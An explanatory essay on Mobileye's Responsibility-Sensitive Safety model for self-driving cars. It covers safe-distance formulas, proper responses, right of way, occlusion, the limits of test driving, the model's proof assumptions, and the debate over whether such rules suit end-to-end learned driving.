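# Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and the shift to end-to-end autonomous driving

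## How self-driving software is built and what is in dispute

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a mathematical model of what a car must do to avoid causing an accident. Mobileye, which supplies carmakers with driver-assistance and self-driving systems, developed it, and *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets it out. RSS mainly consists of formulas for the distance a car must keep from other road users, with limits on braking and steering when it is closer than that. In 2017, most self-driving software consisted of parts that engineers built separately and connected by hand, so a written safety rule was easy to include. Since about 2023, much of the industry has moved to end-to-end driving, in which one learned system, trained as a whole, turns sensor input into a planned path or a control command. People in the field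 now disagree about whether a hand-written rule still belongs in such a car.

### A car brakes ahead

Suppose a car is doing 100 km/h on a motorway, 50 metres behind another, and the driver in front brakes hard.

In the older design, the modular stack, this event passes through a chain of separate programs, which *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists as sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. The cameras record brake lights and a growing image of the car in front. Radar measures how fast the gap is closing, and lidar measures the distance by timing laser pulses. Perception software turns these data into a sensing state, an explicit list of what is around the car, which here includes a slowing vehicle 50 metres ahead in the same lane. Prediction software forecasts the next few seconds, in which the car in front keeps slowing and perhaps stops, while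 a van in the next lane carries on. The planner then picks a path and a speed, either braking in lane or moving over if the van leaves room. Control software converts the choice into brake pressure and steering angle.

A modular system can still use machine learning. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) points out that each module may combine it with signal processing and computer vision. Engineers specify by hand how the work is divided among the modules and the format in which each module passes its results to the next. That format helps them locate faults. If the car brakes late, an engineer can check the log to see whether the sensing state contained the vehicle in front. If it did, the fault lies in a later module.

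The same format also lets errors pass from one part to the next. In Kapse's example, a perception module misreads a traffic light, and a planner that works perfectly sends the car into a collision. A typical detector also loses information by outputting only a box and a label, so the planner never receives other details in the picture, such as a wobbling load. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) add in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that the teams building the parts optimize for different metrics, so a detector can improve on its own benchmark with little benefit to the driving. The practically endless supply of rare situations, known as the long tail, is another problem. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe engineers spending years on special rules for cases that human drivers handle without much thought.

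A learned system handles the same braking car without the list. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, described the company's version in a talk, *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* (2025). One large neural network takes in video and other sensor data and outputs the next action. No intermediate step has to record that there is a vehicle 50 metres ahead. The network learns from examples of driving, so engineers do not write its response to brake lights. Tesla had earlier used separate modules for perception, planning and control, according to a Fortune (2025) article on Wayve, a London start-up that committed to the learned approach sooner. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with a single network in version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, in 2024.

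Elluswamy showed a clip similar to the motorway case, in which a car ahead spins, hits the barrier and bounces back into the Tesla's lane. The Tesla was already braking at roughly 4 m/s² before the other car touched the barrier. A simple prediction module that extended the spinning car's current motion would have predicted that it would leave the road, out of the Tesla's way. Elluswamy infers that the network had modelled the rebound. He may be right, but the clip also fits a simpler explanation, that the network learned to brake when it sees a car sideways because human drivers in the training data do. A single clip chosen by the company is not enough to show which explanation is correct.

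The designs overlap. Many systems called "end-to-end" still use lists of objects, maps of occupied space and even safety filters internally. Guan and colleagues count these systems as end-to-end because their parts are trained together for the final driving behaviour. Tesla's network can also output objects, traffic lights and road edges when engineers ask for them, though the car does not need these outputs to drive.

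### World model, planner and safety specification

The word "software" hides three different roles, and much of the argument about learned driving goes wrong by treating them as one.

A world model represents the car's surroundings and predicts how they will change. In the motorway case, it includes the car in front, the fact that it is slowing, and the possibility that it may stop. A world model can be a table of objects with equations of motion, or a pattern of activity in a neural network that nobody can read directly. Good world models are conditional, meaning that they predict what would follow from each action the car might take, such as how far the gap would shrink under gentle braking and what the van would do if the car moved over.

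The planner chooses what the car does next. Here it might choose to brake at 5 m/s² and stay in lane. Mobileye calls the planner the "driving policy", and its safety methodology page also includes forecasting other people's behaviour under that term. Under the definitions used here, forecasting is part of the world model, whichever component does it.

A safety specification defines which behaviour counts as safe, and it is separate from the planner. For example, it could require a car to brake at no less than a stated rate whenever the gap to the car in front is shorter than the safe distance. This rule does not select an action, because a car could satisfy it by braking harder than the minimum or by having stayed 90 metres back. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote RSS to work with any implementation, so the same specification can apply to a hand-written planner, a neural network or a person.

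The 2017 paper also explains why ordinary engineering standards do not cover the safety of a car's driving decisions. Functional safety, which the automotive standard ISO 26262 covers, concerns broken hardware and buggy code. A car whose components all work as designed can still drive into a wall because its decision logic is bad. The paper calls the soundness of the decisions themselves "nominal safety". According to the paper, there was no known standard for it at the time.

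People will agree on whether there is a car ahead, which makes a world model easier to check, but they can reasonably disagree about what a specification should require, such as when to yield at a junction. Mobileye gives the example of a residential street with cars parked on both sides, where a child could run out. Crawling would be safest, but nobody drives that slowly there because traffic would back up. Somebody has to decide how much risk is reasonable, and Mobileye argues that regulators should set that level openly and numerically.

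Every driver, human or machine, needs something that does the first two jobs, but the third is optional. A learned system can run without a separate specification of acceptable driving, in which case its only standard is whatever its training rewarded.

### Supervised driving, driverless driving and the time between failures

How much a missing specification matters depends on who is there to catch mistakes. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering body SAE International, sets out the usual scale of driving automation, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5. The present argument concerns Levels 2 to 4.

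| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 2, partial automation | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road, supervises throughout, takes over at once when needed |
| 3, conditional automation | Does all the driving within set conditions and asks for help when it reaches their limits | Need not supervise, but must respond to a request to take over |
| 4, high automation | Does all the driving within set conditions and brings the car to a safe state by itself if something fails | Nothing; may be asleep or absent |

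An SAE level applies to the feature that is switched on, not to the car, and it describes how the driver and the system divide the driving rather than how well the system drives. A Level 2 system may handle an entire trip across a city. Nebot and Berrio Perez call supervised systems of this kind, including Tesla's, "L2++", but SAE has no such level. If the software misses the braking car at Level 2, the driver is supposed to brake. At Level 4 there may be nobody in the driver's seat. *Levels of Automation*, from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, summarizes the difference as "You drive, you monitor" at Level 2 and "system drives, you ride" at Level 4.

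Engineers of driverless cars often discuss mean time between failures (MTBF), the average number of driving hours between failures of a stated severity. A supervised system that fails every few hours can still be a decent product, since an attentive driver handles the failures. Once the company allows the driver to look away, it can no longer blame the driver for them. Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, told Carrier Management (2024) that such a system therefore needs a much higher MTBF than human drivers have.

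Mobileye and others use a figure of about 50,000 hours of human driving per accident. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale* derives it from US totals. Dividing 3.2 trillion miles a year by 6 million injury accidents gives about 530,000 miles per accident, or some 53,000 hours at an average of 10 mph. ITS International reported that Shashua reached about the same number with a different calculation. He took one crash per 500,000 miles, doubled the distance because a given driver is at fault in only half of crashes, and divided by 20 mph. The two results agree partly by luck. At 30 mph, the average speed in the 2017 paper, the methods give about 18,000 and 33,000 hours, so the figure is reliable only to an order of magnitude.

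This measure is still enough for Shashua's point. If 50,000 robot cars were on the road at once, each exactly as good as a person by this measure, the fleet would cause one crash every hour. Shashua thought neither regulators nor a business could accept that, and asked for a system a thousand times better. The same fleet would then cause one crash in about six weeks of continuous driving.

By comparison, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2023), in *Are we on the edge of a "ChatGPT moment" for autonomous driving?*, estimated roughly one hour between failures in a live demonstration of Tesla's software. By January 2025, Mobileye's estimate for Tesla was 5 to 10 hours, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond"*. Both figures come from Mobileye, a competitor of Tesla, and are now old. They are comparable with the 50,000 hours only if they count the same kind of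 failure, since a mistake that a supervising driver corrects is not equivalent to an injury crash.

Deaths are rarer still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues took the human rate as one per million hours of driving and proposed a target of one per billion for machines. Demonstrating that rate by test driving would take roughly a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, and a change to the planning software would mean starting again. A car that kills once per billion hours on average has about a 37 per cent chance of completing its first billion with no deaths (the paper proves a looser bound, at least 13.5 per cent), so a clean record of that length does not distinguish it from a car that never kills. They proposed RSS to avoid this problem for the planner by defining what counts as a dangerous decision and proving that the planner never makes one. The perception system would still need statistical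 testing.

*The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) also argues that a good average safety record is not enough. It notes that the human accident rate includes drunk and texting drivers, and that people expect a driver to avoid reckless acts whether or not they end in a crash. A car could beat the average and still occasionally do something that no careful person would do.

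### The bitter lesson

A well-known argument for leaving all of this to learning comes from outside the car industry. In his essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the AI researcher Rich Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", by a large margin. He attributes this to the falling cost of computation. Methods that can use more computation keep improving, while methods built on expert knowledge stop improving when the experts have nothing left to add.

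Sutton's evidence is a recurring pattern in AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge into a system, which always helps in the short term and is satisfying to them. Progress later levels off, and the built-in knowledge even gets in the way. Then the opposite approach, search and learning at scale, produces a breakthrough. This happened in chess in 1997, when massive search beat Kasparov, and in Go some 20 years later. Speech recognition and computer vision followed the same pattern, with learning in place of search. Sutton accepts that human knowledge and computation need not conflict, but says they tend to in practice, if only because time spent on one is taken from the other. Sutton also warns against building in simple ways of thinking about "space, objects, multiple agents", the same things that make up a modular stack's sensing state.

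The same argument extends to driving, where rules about following distances, yielding and overtaking are human knowledge. Fleets supply more driving data every year and chips get cheaper, so scaled learning should outperform hand-written driving rules, as it outperformed hand-written chess knowledge. In an October 2025 post on X, Elluswamy placed end-to-end driving "on the correct side of scaling w.r.t. the bitter lesson." The blogger qwagrox reprints the post in *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*.

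This deserves to be taken seriously as a forecast about planners and world models, but it is an induction from a few fields where failure did little harm. A chess program could lose a million games while learning to win. Sutton's claim is about which methods end up performing best, and his essay doesn't explain how to establish, before a car carries passengers, that its worst mistakes are rare enough. In *Driving The Long Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) grant that more data and computation help, but they call scaling too slow when the target is a tiny error rate on rare, dangerous scenes. They are promoting a rival method, but the gap between a few hours and tens of millions of hours is real.

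The other side can also argue from chess. Programs learned to play and judge positions without human advice, but programmers still supplied the rules, including what counts as a win. By this analogy, a safety specification is like the rules and is compatible with learning. Mobileye takes roughly this view in *Compound AI* (2025), which describes RSS as a set of core safety principles "that don't need to be learned."

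Elluswamy's experience at Tesla supports the opposite view. The talk gives the example of a puddle on a two-way road. Going around it means entering the oncoming lane, which a rule would normally forbid, but this is obviously the right choice when the view is clear and nobody is coming. Elluswamy considers such trade-offs human values that engineers cannot write down in code, at least not well, and that a network learns better from data. If that is also true of safe distances, RSS is more like traditional advice on chess strategy than the rules of chess. It remains an open question whether the bitter lesson applies to the safety specification or only to the world model and the planner.

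## RSS: safe distances, dangerous situations and proper responses

No safety specification can require that a car never be in a crash. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can have others in front, behind and on both sides. If the car on its left swerves into it, its planner cannot prevent the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow from it, and the surrounded car has no such action. Such positions arise on every road with more than two lanes, so a rule against getting into them would keep the car off all those roads.

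When a driver swerves into a car that is keeping to the middle lane, people blame only the driver who swerved. RSS turns this judgement into a definition, under which a car that complies may be in accidents but should never cause one. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz, 2026) traces the idea to the duty of care in tort law. RSS is not a model of legal blame, though. If another car runs a red light and the self-driving car has time to stop, the self-driving car must stop. If it fails to, it shares responsibility for the crash even though its own light was green.

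The car must also rely on assumptions about other drivers. The computer scientist Ichiro Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, compares these assumptions to contracts, under which each driver must keep within certain limits and may plan on the others doing the same. Some physically possible events fall outside these limits. For example, RSS does not require a gap long enough to avoid a crash if a comet hits the car in front and stops it dead.

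Mobileye sums up the model in five rules, which in slightly different words are:

1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Wait for others to give right of way; do not take it.
4. Take care where the view is limited.
5. Avoid a crash whenever that is possible without causing another.

An early draft of the 2017 paper had only the first four. The definitions below follow the paper's sixth version, from October 2018, unless an earlier version is named. The main change in vocabulary is that "blame time" in earlier versions became "danger threshold time" in the sixth.

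### The gap to the car in front

In the motorway example, one car follows another and the driver in front brakes hard. Under RSS, the gap is a safe distance if the rear car would avoid a collision even if the front car braked to a stop at b_max, the hardest braking that others should reasonably have to expect. The calculation assumes that the rear car accelerates at a_accel, the maximum within its limits, during its response time ρ, and then brakes at b_min until it stops. b_min is the minimum braking that the rear car commits to, and it is well below what its brakes can deliver. Hasuo describes it as the hardest braking that is still comfortable.

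The formula adds up the distances. If the rear car starts at speed v_r, it covers v_r·ρ + ½·a_accel·ρ² during the response time and ends it at speed v_r + ρ·a_accel. Stopping from any speed takes the square of the speed divided by twice the braking rate. The front car, starting at v_f, also rolls forward while it brakes, and that distance counts in the rear car's favour:

d_min = max(0, v_r·ρ + ½·a_accel·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a_accel)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max))

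Comparing only the places where the two cars stop is enough to rule out an earlier collision, as long as b_min is smaller than b_max. Once the two speeds are equal, the front car is losing speed faster than the rear car, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end. The "max" covers the case where the front car is so much faster that the sum is negative and any gap is enough.

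Now suppose both cars drive at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a response time of 1 second, a_accel of 2 m/s², b_min of 4 m/s² and b_max of 8 m/s².

| Part of the formula | Distance |
|---|---|
| Rear car at its initial speed during the response time, v_r·ρ | 30 m |
| Extra distance because it accelerates, ½·a_accel·ρ² | 1 m |
| Rear car braking from 32 m/s, (v_r + ρ·a_accel)²/(2·b_min) | 128 m |
| Front car braking from 30 m/s, v_f²/(2·b_max) | −56.25 m |
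| Safe distance, d_min | 102.75 m |

That is a gap of 3.4 seconds, against the two seconds that Mobileye cites as the usual advice to new drivers. Most of the gap comes from assuming that the rear car brakes half as hard as the front one. If the rear car also braked at 8 m/s², 38.75 metres would be enough. With the original values, the car that was following 50 metres behind at 100 km/h would have needed about 91 metres, so it was too close before anyone braked.

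These values are illustrative. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the real ones, and they allow different values for wet or icy roads and for robots, which react faster than people and can brake more effectively. The response time covers everything between the sensor reading and the command to the brakes. In the example, each extra tenth of a second adds nearly 5 metres. When Dehler and colleagues moved a car's trajectory planning to a remote server, the wireless link made the response slower and more variable. Their system allows the remote planner only where the gap is safe at the slower response time, or at least leaves room to switch back to the on-board planner.

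Unlike RSS, automatic emergency braking usually relies on time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018) gives the example of a car travelling at 10 m/s behind one travelling at 9.99 m/s. The closing speed is 1 centimetre per second, so a system that triggers two seconds before contact would not brake until the cars were 2 centimetres apart. With the values above, the RSS formula requires about 23 metres because it accounts for what the front car could do next.

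### Oncoming cars and cars alongside

When two cars drive towards each other, nothing counts in anyone's favour any more. Both accelerate for the response time and then brake, and the gap has to hold both stopping distances:

d_min = ½·(v_1 + v_1,ρ)·ρ + v_1,ρ²/(2·b_correct) + ½·(|v_2| + v_2,ρ)·ρ + v_2,ρ²/(2·b_min)

Here v_1,ρ and v_2,ρ are the two speeds at the end of the response time. Car 1 is in its proper lane and has to brake only at the gentler rate b_correct. Car 2 is driving against the lane's direction, perhaps to overtake, and has to brake harder in the 2017 paper's formula. If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s and b_correct is 3 m/s², the earlier values give a safe distance of about 183 metres.

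The same definition covers a driver who stops, then reverses towards a parking space and hits the car behind. The usual presumption that the rear car is at fault would be unfair here. Because the two cars are moving towards each other, RSS requires both to brake.

Sideways distance works in much the same way, with one complication: no car drives perfectly straight. The model therefore includes a small margin μ, and wobbles within a band of that width count as no sideways movement. With car 1 on the left and speeds to the right positive, the safe lateral distance is

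d_min = μ + max(0, ½·(v_1 + v_1,ρ)·ρ + v_1,ρ²/(2·b_lat) − [½·(v_2 + v_2,ρ)·ρ − v_2,ρ²/(2·b_lat)])

where v_1,ρ = v_1 + ρ·a_lat and v_2,ρ = v_2 − ρ·a_lat. In words, both cars veer towards each other for the response time, then cancel their sideways speed at the rate b_lat, and must end up at least μ apart. Take a response time of 1 second, a_lat of 0.2 m/s², b_lat of 0.8 m/s² and a margin of 10 centimetres. Two cars holding their lanes then need 35 centimetres between them. If one of them is moving across at 1 m/s, they need 2.2 metres.

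### The dangerous situation and the proper response

In RSS, a situation is dangerous only when the longitudinal and lateral distances between two cars are both unsafe, because cars have to be close in both directions to collide. Cars can pass each other a metre apart, for example, because they stay separated laterally. The danger threshold time is the moment just before the situation becomes dangerous.

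From then on, each car must make a proper response, which depends on which distance became unsafe last. If it was the longitudinal distance, the rear car must, after the response time, brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again, while the front car must not brake harder than b_max. Two cars facing each other must both brake to a stop. If the lateral distance became unsafe last, each car must cancel its sideways movement towards the other after the response time. The cars respond in the direction that became unsafe last because that distance was safe until a moment ago, and a safe distance is defined to leave just enough room for braking in that direction to prevent a crash.

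A reckless cut-in shows how RSS assigns responsibility. A self-driving car is doing 30 m/s in its lane, and another car is ten metres ahead in the next lane at the same speed. The longitudinal distance is far below the safe minimum of 102.75 metres, but the cars are in separate lanes, so the situation is not dangerous. The other car then moves across at 1 m/s. When the sides of the cars are 2.2 metres apart, the lateral distance also becomes unsafe, and the proper response is lateral. The self-driving car is not moving sideways, so only the other driver has to respond, by no longer moving across. If that driver carries on and the cars collide, they are responsible for the collision.

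If the other car had moved into the lane 120 metres ahead, the lateral distance would have become unsafe while the longitudinal distance was still safe. If it then slowed and the gap fell below d_min, the self-driving car would have to brake and would be responsible if it didn't. The safe distance also depends on the other car's speed. A car passing at 40 m/s may cut in 59 metres ahead because it needs a longer distance to stop.

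In general, responsibility for a collision depends on what each car did from the danger threshold time onward. A car is responsible if it broke the limits of its proper response at any point in that period, and both cars can be responsible. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* applies this to overtaking on a two-way road. If a driver pulls out when the oncoming car is already too near, the lateral distance is the last to become unsafe, so the driver must return to the lane. If both cars still had room to stop when the driver pulled out, both must brake, and they share responsibility if neither does.

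A car checks its distance to every other road user separately and obeys all the resulting limits together. According to Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, these limits do not conflict, because the proper response is always to slow down along the lane or stop moving across it. The car needs only current positions and speeds, plus a record of which distance became unsafe last, so it does not have to guess what anyone intends. In *Vision Zero*, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose applying the same check to human drivers, with gentler braking that starts earlier and builds up gradually to avoid jolting anyone.

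### Right of way

At a junction, "along the lane" and "across it" stop being useful. Seen from the main road, a car coming up a side street is moving sideways at full speed, and the lateral formula would make main-road traffic brake for everyone who was about to halt at a stop sign. RSS therefore gives routes a priority and counts the longitudinal distance at a crossing as safe if any one of these holds:

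- The car without priority can still stop before it enters the other car's route.
- One car is ahead, meaning nearer to the crossing point, and the car behind could stop in time even if the one ahead braked at b_max.
- The two cars would reach the crossing point at times that cannot overlap, whatever they did within their limits.

The proper response again depends on which condition held just before the danger began. If the car on the side road could still have stopped, it must brake, and the car with priority may drive on. If one car was already ahead, the car behind must brake, even if it has priority. Otherwise, for instance when a car has been creeping out from a stop line, both must brake.

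Right of way is "given, not taken", so a car with priority still has a duty to avoid a collision. A green light only gives priority to a route. Shashua (2017), in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, gives the example of a car that has run a red light and is blocking the junction. A self-driving car with a green light would be at fault if it drove into that car.

When it is unclear which way another car will turn, RSS checks every possible route. Car parks have no set routes, so there RSS works out the arcs that each car could follow while braking, based on the fact that a car moves in a circle when its steering wheel is held still.

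### Hidden cars and pedestrians

The formulas need the speed and position of the other road user, and a car has neither for something it cannot see. A car that assumed the worst about every hidden spot could never pull out past a building, because a sufficiently fast car might always be coming. As a compromise, the October 2018 version requires the car to assume that any hidden spot may contain a road user moving at any speed, unless the resulting situation would be "unreasonable".

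A hidden road user can behave unreasonably by going too fast. An early draft gives the example of a car leaving a car park onto a street with a 30 km/h limit. It suggests that the car could assume nobody is approaching at more than 60 km/h, and edge out slowly enough to be safe against anything up to that speed. The highest speed that counts as reasonable depends on the place and on who has priority. Hidden road users must keep to it too, so a car coming out from behind a parked bus must not go faster than others could reasonably expect.

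A situation is also unreasonable if nobody could have got into it without breaking the rules earlier. Suppose a car follows another that hides a stationary vehicle, and at the last moment the one in between swerves away. To be safe against this, a driver would always have to leave room to stop dead. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put that at 45 metres for 30 m/s and braking at 10 m/s², and reject it because people on motorways commonly keep much less. The follower may instead assume that the car in front is keeping its own safe distance. If that turns out to be wrong and the follower hits the stationary vehicle, there may be nobody to hold clearly responsible. The follower made a permitted assumption, and the driver who swerved was not in the collision. (It is a little odd to reject 45 metres as too long when the basic formula so easily gives 100.)

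RSS calculates safe distances for pedestrians in the same way, with smaller numbers. Someone standing in a residential street could set off in any direction, so the model allows for all of them. With a reaction time of half a second and 2 m/s² for both speeding up and stopping, the pedestrian can cover 50 centimetres before coming to a halt, and cars must be able to stop outside that radius. For someone running at 10 km/h the paper gives about 15 metres, but the same values produce about 5. Pedestrians have priority in residential areas, while cars have it on roads with pavements. Cars on those roads don't have to allow for everyone on the pavement suddenly running out, but they must still brake for a pedestrian who steps into the road at a safe distance.

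The residential street where a child could run out between parked cars is the hardest case. The camera may not pick up the child until the car is 30 centimetres away along the road. To be safe against this, the car would have to stay below 1 m/s, even 5 metres from the parked cars, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rejected as too defensive. In an early draft, and in Mobileye's study of crash scenarios, the car is not responsible if it did not speed up once the child was visible, braked after the response time, and on average moved more slowly than the child until the impact. The draft also derives the steady speed at which a car at a lateral distance x from the hidden spot can always meet this test:

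v_max = b_min·(−ρ + √(ρ² + 2x/b_min))

With half a second to respond and braking at 4 m/s², this gives 9 km/h at 2 metres from the parked cars and 17 km/h at 5 metres. Even 17 km/h is slow for most streets. The October 2018 version has a looser rule, under which the car may assume that a hidden pedestrian would step out at no more than a set speed. If regulators set that speed at walking pace, the car does not have to allow for a child running out, and it complies with the model even if it hits one.

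### Avoiding a crash that somebody else caused

Under the duties described so far, the self-driving car in the reckless cut-in could continue at 30 m/s and let the crash happen, since the other driver would be responsible. The fifth rule therefore requires the car behind to brake at least moderately after a dangerous cut-in, even though it did nothing wrong. More generally, it must take any evasive action that prevents a crash without causing another. Mobileye's *RSS Explained* (2019) gives an example in which the car ahead swerves and reveals an object in the road that is too close to stop for. If the next lane is free, the self-driving car must move into it.

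Mobileye has changed its position on whether the car may break traffic law to avoid a collision. Shashua wrote in 2017 that the car may cross a solid line to escape one. The 2019 text requires evasion only where the car can do so "safely and legally". Mobileye's current description again allows the car to break rules about lane lines and shoulders. This is surely the better reading, because the rule is meant to put avoiding the crash first.

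However, the car may not cause a milder crash to avoid a worse one. Shashua argues that it cannot judge severity reliably. For example, there could be a baby in the back of the car it hits instead. Taken literally, the rule also forbids scraping an empty parked car to miss a child, which most people would want a driver to do. Shashua accepts that society might prefer a different rule. He suggests one that makes whoever started the chain of events responsible for all the collisions in it, but Mobileye did not include this in the model.

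### Soundness and usefulness

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say a good model should be sound and useful. It is sound if, whenever it clears the self-driving car of responsibility, human common sense clearly agrees. It may therefore blame the car in doubtful cases. It is useful if engineers can efficiently build a planner that never causes accidents and still keeps up the normal flow of traffic. Each property is easy to achieve alone, since a model that always blamed the car would be sound and one that never blamed it would be useful. Later versions list a third goal separately, that checking compliance should not require simulating every possible future. The proof is meant to make that unnecessary.

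Mobileye bases its claim that the model is sound on 37 NHTSA crash types, which cover 99.4 per cent of crashes involving light vehicles. Shashua wrote in 2017 that all 37 fitted the model, but the published analysis excludes mechanical failures, loss of control and collisions with stationary objects, because these do not involve several road users. It also leaves roads without lanes for later. Mobileye itself decided whom a reasonable person would blame in each type of crash, so the analysis tests the model against the company's own view of common sense.

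Mobileye concedes one awkward case. A car without priority pulls out, and the car with priority could stop but does not. Under RSS, only the car with priority is to blame, though most people would also put some of the blame on the car that pulled out. Mobileye answers that this only makes the model stricter on a self-driving car that has priority. That is true, but the self-driving car can also be the one that pulls out. RSS then clears it where common sense would not, which violates soundness.

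To show that RSS is useful, the 2017 paper suggests putting reasonable values into the formulas to see that ordinary manoeuvres stay well within the safe distances. It also cites a demonstration in which a car handled a difficult double merge. However, the same parameters determine both usefulness and soundness, so values that improve one can weaken the other. Lowering b_max from 8 to 6 m/s² shortens the gap at 30 m/s from 103 metres to 84, which suits traffic better. But if the driver in front then brakes at 7 m/s² for a child in the road and the self-driving car runs into the back of that car, the driver in front is responsible under RSS.

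## What the RSS proof guarantees and what it assumes

RSS comes with a mathematical proof that a planner following its rules never causes an accident. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted a proof partly because demonstrating safety statistically would take an impractical number of test hours. They also doubted that, if a self-driving car killed a child, the public would accept as an answer the statistic that such cars have half as many accidents as human drivers.

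### The case against test driving

The first lemma in the 2017 paper proves the 13.5 per cent lower bound on the probability of a clean test record. Suppose a system has a probability p of failing in any given hour, with p below 0.1, and engineers test it for 1/p independent hours. The probability that they see no failure is (1 − p)^(1/p). Because 1 − p is at least e^(−2p) for p in this range, that probability is at least e^(−2), or about 13.5 per cent, no matter how small p is.

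A system that causes ten deaths per billion hours, ten times the target, has more than a one-in-three chance of completing 100 million hours of testing without a death. Even a billion hours without a death would be weak evidence that a system meets the target. Engineers would need about three billion such hours for 95 per cent confidence.

A fleet of a million cars, each driving for an hour a day, would cover a billion hours in less than three years. The case against testing therefore depends heavily on a second claim. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that engineers have to start testing again after any change to the planning software, "even of a single line of code".

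They argue for this claim but do not prove it, since the lemma concerns one fixed system. They reason that other drivers react to what the car does, so a new planner will meet different traffic from the old one, and recordings of earlier trips do not contain the new reactions. (Recordings are more useful for testing perception, because what the cameras see depends much less on the car's decisions.) In their view, a simulator doesn't solve the problem either, because it may predict one planner's accident rate accurately and still be wrong about how people would respond to an odd manoeuvre that only the next planner makes.

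The claim is too strong for changes that affect few commands. Suppose engineers feed a billion recorded hours into a new version of the planner, and it issues the same commands as the old one in all but one hour in 10,000. Until the first command that differs, both versions would have met the same traffic, so the old recording is still valid evidence. The engineers need new evidence only about what happens after the commands diverge. If the new version fails in fewer than one in 100,000 of those cases, it adds less than one failure per billion hours. Checking that takes hundreds of thousands of trials that recreate the traffic realistically, but not another billion hours. The claim is close to right for a learned planner, because retraining a neural network tends to change almost every command a little.

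### From the next step to the whole journey

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues can prove things about a planner because they restrict only its next step. Otherwise, they would have to account for harmless-looking actions that could begin a chain of events ending in a crash ten minutes later, and no computer can check every possible future.

An early draft gives the rule for one car following another. At each time step, the rear car's planner may choose any acceleration that will still leave a safe distance at the next step, even if the front car brakes as hard as the model allows. If no such acceleration exists, the rear car must brake at the rate used to calculate the safe distance.

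In the earlier example, both cars travel at 30 m/s and the safe distance is 102.75 metres. If the planner makes a decision every tenth of a second, a gap of 110 metres allows the rear car to accelerate at 2 m/s². Even if the front car braked at 8 m/s² during that step, the gap would shrink only to 109.95 metres, still more than the safe distance of 107.5 metres at the new speeds. With a gap of 105 metres, the rear car cannot safely hold its speed, because the same braking would raise the safe distance to 105.7 metres. Slowing at 1 m/s² would be just enough to keep the gap safe.

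The proof is by induction on time. The car starts at a safe distance. At any later moment, either the planner has just found an acceleration that kept the gap safe, or the car has been braking since the last moment when the gap was safe. In the second case there is no collision, because a safe distance is by definition long enough for braking to prevent one. Checking a single step therefore covers the rest of the journey, and the planner can revise its longer plans at any time.

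The October 2018 version extends the argument to any number of cars on a multi-lane road. If all of them make the proper response whenever a situation becomes dangerous, none of them collide. A second induction, on the distance between two road users, covers those that cannot see each other. It starts with two cars 10 centimetres apart, which must be able to see each other. If a third vehicle hides two cars from each other when they are further apart, it is nearer to each of them than they are to each other, so the induction has already shown that it responds properly to both. According to the paper, the two hidden cars will then behave as if they could see each other. The printed proof considers only views blocked by a vehicle. Where a building blocks the view, safety depends on everyone keeping to the speeds that others may assume.

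Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this result "Utopia is possible", and it requires every road user to comply. A single self-driving car among human drivers gets a weaker guarantee. Other people may still hit it, but it will not be responsible for a collision as long as several premises hold:

- The car starts in a situation that is not dangerous.
- Its sensing state contains every relevant road user, with the correct position, speed and possible routes.
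- Other road users brake, accelerate and swerve no harder than the limits in the model.
- The car responds within the response time ρ and can brake at b_min or harder.
- b_min is no larger than b_max.
- The rules cover the situation that the car is in.
- The software does what the rules require.

Several of these assumptions are claims about the physical world, which mathematics cannot establish. For instance, the limits on other drivers describe reasonable behaviour, and many cars can exceed them. The "100% guarantee" that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues promise for the planner depends on these assumptions.

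### Logical and machine-checked versions

Hasuo restates RSS in terms that logicians use for computer programs. Each rule has a condition and a response. The condition may mention only present values, such as current speeds and positions, so that a car can check it instantly. Whoever proposes the rule must prove that carrying out the response avoids a collision if the car begins it while the condition holds. A car therefore never collides if, at every moment, it either satisfies some rule's condition or is carrying out a response that it began while that response's condition held.

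That theorem has a short proof, but showing that a real car satisfies it is much harder. Hasuo gives two reasons. Planning software contains numerical optimization and machine learning, which are difficult to reason about. The rules must also cover every moment of driving, and each type of scenario needs its own rule and proof. Hasuo still thinks the work is worthwhile because a proved rule stays valid and can be used for decades. The mathematics will stay valid, but the values used in it will change with brakes and tyres.

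His version also requires the self-driving car to act responsibly, since other drivers rely on it to do so. He argues for this part only informally. Principles such as not cutting in "recklessly" would need a precise definition before anything about them could be strictly proved. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) tries to fill part of this gap by translating the rules into a logic of obligation. The original paper expresses RSS through equations of motion, which can't be used to derive the rules' logical consequences or check their consistency, so ambiguities can go unnoticed.

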